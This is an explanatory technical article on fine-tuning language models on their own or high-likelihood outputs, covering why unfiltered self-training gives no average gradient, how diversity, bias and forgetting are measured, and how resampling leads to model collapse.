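# Training language models on their own likely responses: effects on diversity, bias and generalisation

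## What it means to train a model on its own likely responses

Language models generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Broadly, developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on example responses. People used to write most of these examples, but language models now generate many of them. Often the model being trained answers a set of questions, and developers then train it on its own answers. In a related practice, developers use responses from people or other models, but choose ones to which the model being trained already assigns a high probability.

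Training a model on its own responses is appealing partly because other sources of training data are expensive or limited. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that human-written solutions to programming problems are expensive, and that a model trained on a stronger model's answers is limited by the stronger model's abilities. Lambert points out in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy from.

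Researchers disagree about what this training does. Some think it makes a model's responses less varied, because common responses crowd out rare ones. Others think it brings out ability that the model already has but seldom shows in a single answer. A third view is that it protects what the model already knows, because familiar text calls for smaller changes to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). All three views must be consistent with the mathematical result that training a model on plain, unfiltered samples of its own output does not, on average, push its weights in any direction.

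### Likelihood, sampling and fine-tuning

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole response y, also called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

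p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so a long response has a tiny likelihood however ordinary it is. Researchers therefore usually average the log-probabilities of the tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, is low for text that the model predicts well. A high-likelihood response is one to which the base model (the model before the fine-tuning in question) gives high probability, whether a person or a model wrote it.

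To produce text, software draws each token at random according to these probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The most common adjustment is temperature, written T. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model's possible answers to a question are A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

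Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top-p of 0.8 removes answer C and raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.67 and 0.33. Milder settings also restrict sampling more than they appear to. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used a top-p of 0.95 on a small Qwen model and found that at 73% of steps the leading token held at least 95% of the probability, so it was the only token that could be sampled.

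Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response in a dataset, given its prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as using the same objective as pretraining, with two main differences in practice. First, the loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to predict only the response. Second, the learning rate is lower. The open model OLMo 2, for example, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The objective does not depend on whether a response is correct or where it came from.

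### Probable, self-generated and selected

People often conflate three properties of a response when they discuss "training on the model's own outputs". A response can be probable under the base model. It can be self-generated, meaning that it was sampled from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. It can also be selected, meaning that it passed a check by a verifier, such as an answer key, unit tests or another model's judgement. Each property can occur without the other two.

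A stock textbook sentence such as "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level" is neither self-generated nor selected if it goes into a training set without any check, yet almost any model gives it high probability.

Self-generated text can be unlikely under the model that produced it. As a stress test, Zhang and colleagues sampled programming solutions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 2, with no truncation and no test of correctness. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and some began sensibly but turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. At temperature 1, the same model would give most of this text a very low probability.

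A response can be selected even if the base model was unlikely to produce it. For example, a program from another developer's model might pass every unit test but be written in a style that the base model rarely produces. Lambert reports that some pipelines that filter responses draw them from several models, so such cases do arise.

In practice the properties overlap. Samples at temperature 1 are mostly fairly probable, and a filter for correctness tends to favour probable responses too. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) found that when Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered problems from the MATH benchmark, its correct answers tended to have noticeably higher likelihoods than its incorrect ones. So an experiment that replaces unchecked human text with filtered self-generated text can change all three properties at once, and its result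 alone will not show which mattered.

### The main procedures

Raw self-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own samples without checking their quality. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, using an altered temperature and truncation. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned on the rest. The share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved in a single attempt on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

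Rejection sampling adds a step in which researchers check several sampled responses and keep only those that pass for fine-tuning. An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A model saw a few worked examples and wrote out its reasoning for each question in a dataset. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to generate new reasoning. They checked only the final answer, assuming that reasoning which reaches a correct answer is better. Questions the model never answered correctly contributed nothing, so the researchers also showed it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt. The model generated this text itself, but the text may be improbable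 under the prompt without the hint. Lambert writes that practitioners now usually check responses with a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and sample 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

A developer without an answer key can have the model answer each question many times and treat the most common final answer as correct. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early version of this method by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, who used it to improve a model's reasoning without labelled data. Majority voting is still a check in the sense above, although the model itself is the only source of the standard.

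On-policy reinforcement learning samples responses from the current version of the model, scores them, updates the weights to favour the high-scoring ones, then samples again from the updated model. A widely used variant called GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, so training makes below-average responses less likely. On-policy reinforcement learning is closely related to rejection sampling. Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but their procedure takes many training steps on one batch of samples, whereas on-policy training keeps drawing new samples from the updated model.

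In context-guided self-distillation, the model serves as its own teacher. It predicts a response twice, once from the prompt alone and once with extra information such as a correct solution, and training pulls the first predictions towards the second. Lambert gives the example of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge model inserts a hint wherever it finds a common bug in Composer's attempts. Composer is then trained towards its own continuation after the hint.

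### Why unfiltered samples give no push on average

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to response y. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. SFT on a response y moves the weights along ∇ log p(y). If the responses are unfiltered samples at temperature 1, then y turns up with probability p(y), and the average direction at the starting weights is

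Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y) divided by p(y), so the factor p(y) cancels. The rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Zhang and colleagues give this derivation and call naive self-training a fixed point.

The three-answer example shows the cancellation. Each time A comes up in the training data, its logit receives a push of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each time B or C comes up, A's logit receives a push of −0.6. Since A comes up 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and the same sum gives zero for B and for C. More generally, if the training responses follow some other distribution q, the average push on each logit is q − p, a form that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, also use. It makes the possible departures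 easy to compute:

| Training responses | Shares of A, B, C | Average push on the logits of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, temperature 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Unfiltered, temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | +0.18, −0.10, −0.08 |
| Unfiltered, temperature 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | −0.13, +0.03, +0.09 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +0.07, +0.03, −0.10 |
| Answer key accepts only B | 0, 1, 0 | −0.60, +0.70, −0.10 |
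| Majority vote accepts only A | 1, 0, 0 | +0.40, −0.30, −0.10 |

If a model changes anyway, the change must come from sampling noise, altered decoding or selection.

Noise matters because real datasets are finite. Ten samples from the example will miss C about 35% of the time, and a model that fits those samples perfectly then loses C permanently, since later rounds can only sample what is left. Over many repetitions, the average share of C stays at 0.1, so noise doesn't bias the model towards any particular answer, but it does reduce spread. Entropy, a measure of spread, starts at 0.90 nats in the example and averages 0.78 after a perfect fit to ten samples. This is one way that model collapse, the loss of rare content over repeated rounds, can happen. Training several times on the same samples reduces spread further, because each pass fits the model more closely to the chance variations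 in one dataset.

Altered decoding shifts the model systematically, and the table shows that the shift can go in either direction. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, prove that training on sharpened samples moves the model in a direction that lowers its Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy. Sharpening here means raising the probability of each whole response to a power above 1 and rescaling. Whether this helps depends on the starting model. In their simplest example the model is a bell curve, and sharpening improves it if it is wider than the true distribution but damages it if it is already too narrow. The result applies only loosely to real text, because ordinary temperature acts token by token. Context-guided self-distillation also belongs here, because a hint in the prompt changes the distribution that the model learns from.

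Selection produces the largest changes in the table, and whether they help depends entirely on the check used to select responses. If B is the correct answer, selecting with the answer key makes this minority answer more likely, while selecting by majority vote makes it even less likely.

Sumit and colleagues tested the identity directly. Their model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. With two passes over each answer and sampling truncated at a top-p of 0.95, the entropy of its generated answers fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. Most of the fall came from the second pass and the rest from truncation. With a single pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats before training and 0.296 at the end, but the model's confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still drifted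 downwards. That run used a single random seed.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own unfiltered answers, sampled at temperature 1 throughout, and its average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.2 to 44.6. (Starting with samples at a lower temperature raised it to 55.0.) This does not contradict the identity, because their training did not meet its conditions. They took two training steps on each batch of samples, and they averaged the loss over tokens, where the derivation above requires a sum over each response. Averaging gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one, so a small average update remains even when the samples are exact. Li and colleagues work out this effect but do not claim that it caused the gain, and the cause is still unclear.

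## How diversity, bias and generalisation are measured

A fall in entropy like the one Sumit and colleagues recorded does not show that a model's answers have become more alike in meaning or that the model solves fewer problems. Several disputes about self-training depend on which measure the researchers chose.

### Token entropy

The entropy of a single step in a response is −Σ p log p, where the sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary and p is each token's probability. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and largest if all tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over all the steps. Measuring entropy takes little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities.

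Average token entropy gives every token equal weight, however much depends on it. Suppose a model writes 100-token proofs, and its only choice is at the first token, where it picks an algebraic or a geometric approach with equal probability. Its average entropy is 0.69/100, or about 0.007 nats per token. Another model always takes the algebraic approach but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten places. Its average entropy is ten times as high, although it always gives essentially the same proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports this problem in real training runs, where token entropy was a poor guide to how many strategies a model used.

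### Variety of wording

Most other measures compare whole responses. Researchers sample several responses to a prompt, often 16, and compute how much they differ.

Distinct-n counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and divides the number of different ones by the total. Long texts repeat more words, so the score falls with length even when the vocabulary is just as rich. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. For single tokens the formula is

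EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

where N is the number of different tokens in the responses, C is the total number of tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. A given token fails to appear in C uniformly random draws with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the denominator is the number of different tokens that such draws would produce on average.

With a vocabulary of 1,000, a 100-token text containing 80 different tokens scores 0.80 on distinct-1 and 0.84 on EAD. A 1,000-token text containing 500 different tokens scores 0.50 on distinct-1 but 0.79 on EAD.

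The correction is approximate, because words are far from equally common. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady as length increased on film subtitles and Reddit posts but declined on Twitter data. Across ten dialogue systems tested on everyday conversations, EAD agreed with human ratings of diversity better than distinct-1 did, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.42 respectively.

EAD still measures only wording. "The film was dreadful" and "I hated that movie" share no words, so they count as completely different.

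### Variety of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers often use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. SBERT diversity, named after the Sentence-BERT family of embedding models, is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses. A score near 0 means that the responses' vectors point in nearly the same direction. Two different proofs of one theorem may still get similar vectors, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

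Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, score each ordered pair of responses +1 for contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for entailment, then add up the scores. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a rescaled version. They take the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction for each pair, average this over all pairs, and subtract the average from 1. Their score is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if the pairs are neutral on balance, and above 1 if contradictions predominate.

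NLI diversity has three weaknesses. First, a high score may reflect a real range of opinions or just an inconsistent model, and on a factual question two contradictory answers cannot both be right. Second, most different stories neither imply nor contradict each other, so the score hardly separates slightly different stories from very different ones. Third, NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues match the sentences of long responses by position. The same points in a different order can therefore look like different content.

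Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that works like a count of distinct responses. Given n responses, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unlike to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate groups of responses. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

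Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If four responses are identical, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 0, so the score is 1. If the four responses form two identical pairs that have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is log 2, so the score is 2. If three responses are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75.

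As the number of distinct groups of responses increases, the Vendi score keeps growing while the average distance between responses levels off. In the table below, 16 responses are divided into equal groups, with identical responses within each group and a cosine similarity of 0 between responses from different groups.

| Number of groups | SBERT diversity | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
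| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

A model that goes from sixteen kinds of answer to eight has lost half its variety, but its SBERT diversity falls by only 7%.

Rare responses contribute little to the Vendi score. One odd response among 16 otherwise identical ones raises it from 1 to only 1.26, which matters when testing whether training removes rare content first. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare groups more weight. The Vendi score also does not measure quality, so the multilingual gibberish that Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 2 might well count as very diverse. Friedman and Dieng advise using a separate quality measure alongside it.

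### How well the measures track diversity

Stasaski and Hearst compared several measures on two collections of dialogue responses that Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant had built. In one, a model produced the responses at different temperatures, so wording and meaning varied together. In the other, people wrote sets of responses that varied widely in wording but had either high or low variety in content. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with temperature in the first collection and with the instruction to vary the content in the second.

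| Measure | Model samples | Human-written sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human raters | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n tracks temperature very well but content poorly, so validating a diversity measure only by changing the temperature does not show that the measure captures meaning. On the human-written sets, the confidence intervals for Sentence-BERT and NLI overlap, and the gap between them is too small to rank them.

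Average distances did less well in a larger test. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were from each other. On Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy ranked the collections most reliably, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, which is how SBERT diversity is calculated. However, its performance varied considerably with the embedding model, and 10,000 sentences on dozens of topics are very different from 16 answers to one question. The results therefore support reporting a second measure alongside SBERT diversity more than they support discarding it.

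The second measure should also be independent of the first. Karouzos and colleagues point out that they compute SBERT diversity and the Vendi score from the same embeddings, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. When Karouzos and colleagues gave story prompts to Olmo 3, an open model family, wording diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in a fully trained one, while diversity of meaning (SBERT) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only EAD would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. Some of the rise may come from the pretrained model repeating itself, which would lower its EAD.

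### Sampling settings

Lowering the sampling temperature makes responses less varied without any training. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. If researchers sampled a base model at 1 and its fine-tuned version at 0.5, they would measure this drop of about a third even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

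Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for their pretrained model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every model helps isolate the effect of training on the weights, while using each model's recommended settings shows what users will get. A model can lose variety under one approach but not the other. Scores from papers that use different settings are not comparable.

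### Variety per prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. To measure per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they took the first response to each prompt and scored those 500 responses as one set.

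A model that gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, but answers different questions differently, has no per-prompt diversity but may have plenty across prompts. A model can also have high per-prompt diversity but little across prompts. For example, if it answers every request for a story by picking at random from the same 16 plots, 16 responses to one prompt will contain about ten different plots, but responses to 500 prompts will never contain more than 16. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) makes the same point about dialogue systems. Diversity across prompts also depends on how varied the prompts are, so it is only useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

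### Pass@k

For questions with checkable answers, researchers can measure whether extra attempts solve extra problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one question, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 4, there are C(14, 4) = 1,001 groups without a correct answer out of C(16, 4) = 1,820. That is 0.55 of them, so pass@4 is 0.45. Researchers then average over questions.

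A simpler method takes 2/16 as the chance of success on each attempt and computes 1 − (14/16)⁴, which is 0.41. This estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is convex, so errors in the estimate of p raise it more than they lower it. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased because every group of k answers is a fair sample of k attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of questions and never solves the rest. The first scores 0.50 with one attempt, 0.75 with two, 0.94 with four and almost exactly 1 with 16, while the second scores 0.60 however many attempts it gets. Two versions of Olmo 3 switched order in this way on the HumanEval coding benchmark between one attempt and 16. If a paper reports only pass@1, a change that reduced the range of problems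 a model can solve can therefore look like a pure improvement.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues use the slope of the pass@k curve to measure what they call functional diversity, the rate at which further samples solve new problems. A flat curve may not mean low diversity, because a model that already solves nearly everything on the first attempt has little room to improve. High pass@k scores can also come from luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 0.99. Using pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards, which is realistic for code with unit tests but less so for an essay.

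### Separating lost errors from lost variety

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less diverse on every measure above, because wrong answers differ from right ones and often from each other. Few people would object to that loss. To distinguish it from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute SBERT diversity twice for each model, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones.

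Suppose that training reduces diversity over all outputs from 0.40 to 0.15, and diversity over correct outputs from 0.20 to 0.10. Narrowing among correct outputs then accounts for 0.10 of the total loss of 0.25, or 40%. The other 60% comes from removing wrong outputs.

The method needs a verifier, so it does not work for stories or opinions. It also needs at least two correct outputs to a question, which a weak base model may manage only on easy questions. Unless researchers restrict the comparison to questions that both models can answer, the two scores may come from different sets of questions. A Vendi score also cannot exceed the number of responses. If a base model gives eight correct answers out of 16 and the trained model gives 15, the trained model can reach a higher score, so the comparison will tend to understate how much training reduced diversity.

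### Generalisation and forgetting

Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as performance on familiar test data minus performance on shifted test data. Their summarisation models, for example, trained on Reddit posts, so the familiar test set consists of other Reddit posts and the shifted one of news articles. The gap is informative only alongside the two scores, because a weaker model can have a smaller gap. A model that scores 50% on Reddit and 48% on news has a smaller gap than one that scores 70% and 60%, even though it does worse on both.

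Forgetting concerns tasks outside the training objective. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) train a model on one task and report the gain, which is the increase in its accuracy on that task, and the drop, which is the average decrease in its accuracy on other tasks. They train on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and the other tasks include competition mathematics and two safety tests.

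An average drop across tasks can hide a serious loss on one of them. If accuracy falls by 20 points on a safety test and rises by 5 on each of four other tasks, the average drop is zero. The gain on the target task and the drop on other tasks also depend on how intensively the model is trained. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also led to worse performance on the target task, so a fair way to compare two methods is to measure their drops when their gains are similar.

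KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model's probabilities, whether or not its accuracy has changed. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

and the order matters. Take the three-answer model again, and suppose training removes answer C and leaves A and B with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The divergence KL(trained‖base) is log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, which is small. But KL(base‖trained) is infinite, because the base model gives C a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it none. A developer who monitors only KL(trained‖base) could watch rare answers vanish at very little apparent cost.

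Forward KL, or KL(target‖model), is large if a model rarely produces something common in the target distribution it is learning to match. Reverse KL, or KL(model‖target), is large if the model often produces something rare in the target. Chen and colleagues show that SFT minimises forward KL towards the distribution its training responses come from. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL towards a version of the starting model reweighted by reward.

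KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities have changed from the base model's, but not whether the change is an improvement, since learning to answer correctly also changes them. It also depends on the prompts, because a model may stay close to the base model on arithmetic questions but change a great deal on medical ones.

### Bias between groups

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measures gender bias with short professional biographies. For each profession, the likelihood gap is the average negative log-likelihood the model assigns to women's biographies minus the average for men's. A positive gap means that the model assigns lower probability to the women's biographies. Some of the gap may be unrelated to gender, because the biographies also differ in length and subject matter.

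The CrowS-Pairs benchmark controls for such differences by using pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% indicates no overall preference. Another benchmark, SoFA, adjusts for the likelihood of the word that names the group, because some of these words are rarer than others.

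A likelihood gap may not affect the model's decisions, so Proskurina and colleagues also compare its error rates for men and women. The model sees a biography and chooses between two professions. For each profession, they take the share of men's biographies that the model labels correctly and subtract the share for women. If the model recognises 70% of male nurses and 90% of female nurses, the gap is −0.20. If the gap for professors is +0.20, the two would average to zero, so they average the squares instead, which gives 0.04. The measure also improves if the model becomes equally poor at recognising men and women.

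General measures of quality do not reveal these gaps. In experiments by Proskurina and colleagues, perplexity improved while bias grew. They computed perplexity on each round's training data, which from the first synthetic round onwards was largely the model's own writing. Low perplexity on such text may mean only that it has become more predictable. Perplexity on human text that the model has not seen would be a better test of quality.

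Self-preference is a different kind of bias, and it matters most when a model acts as the verifier for its own training data. The simplest score is how often a model, as judge, picks its own response over another model's. If it picks its own 65% of the time, it may be biased, or its responses may be better. A more useful score subtracts the rate at which people prefer the same responses. If people choose them 55% of the time, the excess is 10 percentage points. Researchers also need to swap the order of the two responses, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Even then, the excess does not show that the model recognises its own work, because it may favour any text it finds predictable (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it.

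## The view that self-generated data narrows a model

The argument that self-generated data narrows a model starts with answers lost by chance. Even with unaltered sampling, a finite sample of a model's own answers can miss a rare one, as with answer C in the earlier example, and a model that fits the sample perfectly then loses that answer for good. Over many rounds, such losses can lead to model collapse, which eventually harms quality as well as diversity.

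### How resampling loses rare answers

Take a model that gives answer i to some question with probability pᵢ. Draw N answers from it, set the new probabilities equal to the shares in that sample, and repeat. Simpson diversity, the chance that two independent answers differ, shows what happens:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Each answer's expected share stays the same, but the expected square of the share does not. A sample share has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so its expected square is pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Since Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals D, adding up over all the answers gives

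expected D after one round = D − D/N = D × (1 − 1/N).

With N = 100, expected diversity falls by 1% in the first round, by 10% over ten rounds and by half over 69.

Rare answers disappear much faster. An answer with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of being absent from N samples, which is 37% for p = 0.01 and N = 100. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and fifty others 1% of the time each. With 100 samples per round, it loses on average about 18 of the fifty in the first round, while Simpson diversity falls by only 1%. Within ten rounds it loses about 42, and Simpson diversity falls by only 10%.

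Geneticists call the same process genetic drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares it to the Wright–Fisher model, in which random reproduction in a finite population eventually leaves a single variant of a gene. In a language model, one answer eventually takes over, and each answer's chance of doing so equals its original share. Averaging over many runs hides this outcome. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging a single run, since developers of large models can afford only one.

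A complete takeover can take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) considers a simple word-sequence model with a corpus of about a million tokens, for which earlier theory guaranteed total collapse only after about a million rounds. The paper instead bounds the number of distinct symbols left after each round, which falls much sooner. With a million samples per round, any given sample has about a 2% chance of having descendants after 100 rounds. On average, at most about 20,000 distinct symbols would then remain, although Simpson diversity would have fallen by only 0.01%.

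### The founding experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually has much less variance. They name two causes besides finite samples: a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit even when the network could.

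They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each 64-token block of the original articles, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another in the same way. They ran each experiment five times.

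When Shumailov and colleagues trained models for five epochs per generation and kept none of the original data, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, which they describe as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they trained for ten epochs and mixed in a random 10% of the original data each generation, the degradation was minor. The two settings differ in training length as well as data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the original text.

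Over the generations, the models narrowed and accumulated errors at the same time. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a growing tail of text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

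The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which follows several continuations at once (five here) and keeps the most probable. Beam search systematically favours likely text, much as a low temperature does, so the experiment does not test the resampling argument in isolation.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such favouritism in image models. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained each generation of models from scratch, using StyleGAN2 for photographs of faces and a diffusion model for handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real images that the model's output covers.

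When Alemohammad and colleagues trained models only on synthetic data with unbiased sampling, quality and diversity both fell. Cross-hatched artefacts spread over the generated faces, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When they biased sampling towards typical images, quality held up or improved, but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed realistic, but the images of each digit became nearly identical.

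A bell curve shows why biased sampling has this effect. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples shrinks its variance to zero with certainty. This happens even if sampling is unbiased, though larger samples can then make the loss as slow as one likes. Their bias parameter λ multiplies the variance of the samples in each generation, so at λ = 0.7 the expected variance after five rounds is 0.7⁵, or 17% of the original, however many samples are drawn.

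### Replacing old data or adding to it

Most of these experiments discard old data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that discarding it causes the collapse, and that real training sets tend to grow because new text is added to the old.

The resampling model shows the difference. Suppose the original N samples stay in the pool, and each round adds N more from the current model. In round t the new samples make up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, which shrinks their effect on each share by that factor and the resulting variance by its square. Round t therefore multiplies expected diversity by

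1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²).

The terms 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … add up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, so the total proportional loss never exceeds about 0.65/N, however many rounds follow. With N = 100, that limit is about 0.65%, less than the loss from a single round of replacement.

The same calculation works for other ways of assembling the data. The table gives the share of the starting diversity that remains on average when N = 100.

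| Training data in round t | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 new samples only | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 100 × (t + 1) new samples only | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| 100 samples, each with a 10% chance of coming from the original distribution | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| All earlier data plus 100 new samples | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| The original 100 plus 100 new samples | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the loss of diversity but does not stop it, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Including a little original data in every round puts a limit on the loss.

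The share of any one rare answer is less stable than total diversity. If old data stay in the pool, an answer that starts at 1% can never vanish from it, but its share settles at a random level with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so some rare answers become far rarer while others double their share.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a parallel result for linear regression, in which each model learns from noisy labels that the previous one produced. If c is the first model's expected error, the expected error after n fits is c × n when new data replace the old. When the data accumulate, it is c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65c. After ten fits the two errors are 10c and 1.55c.

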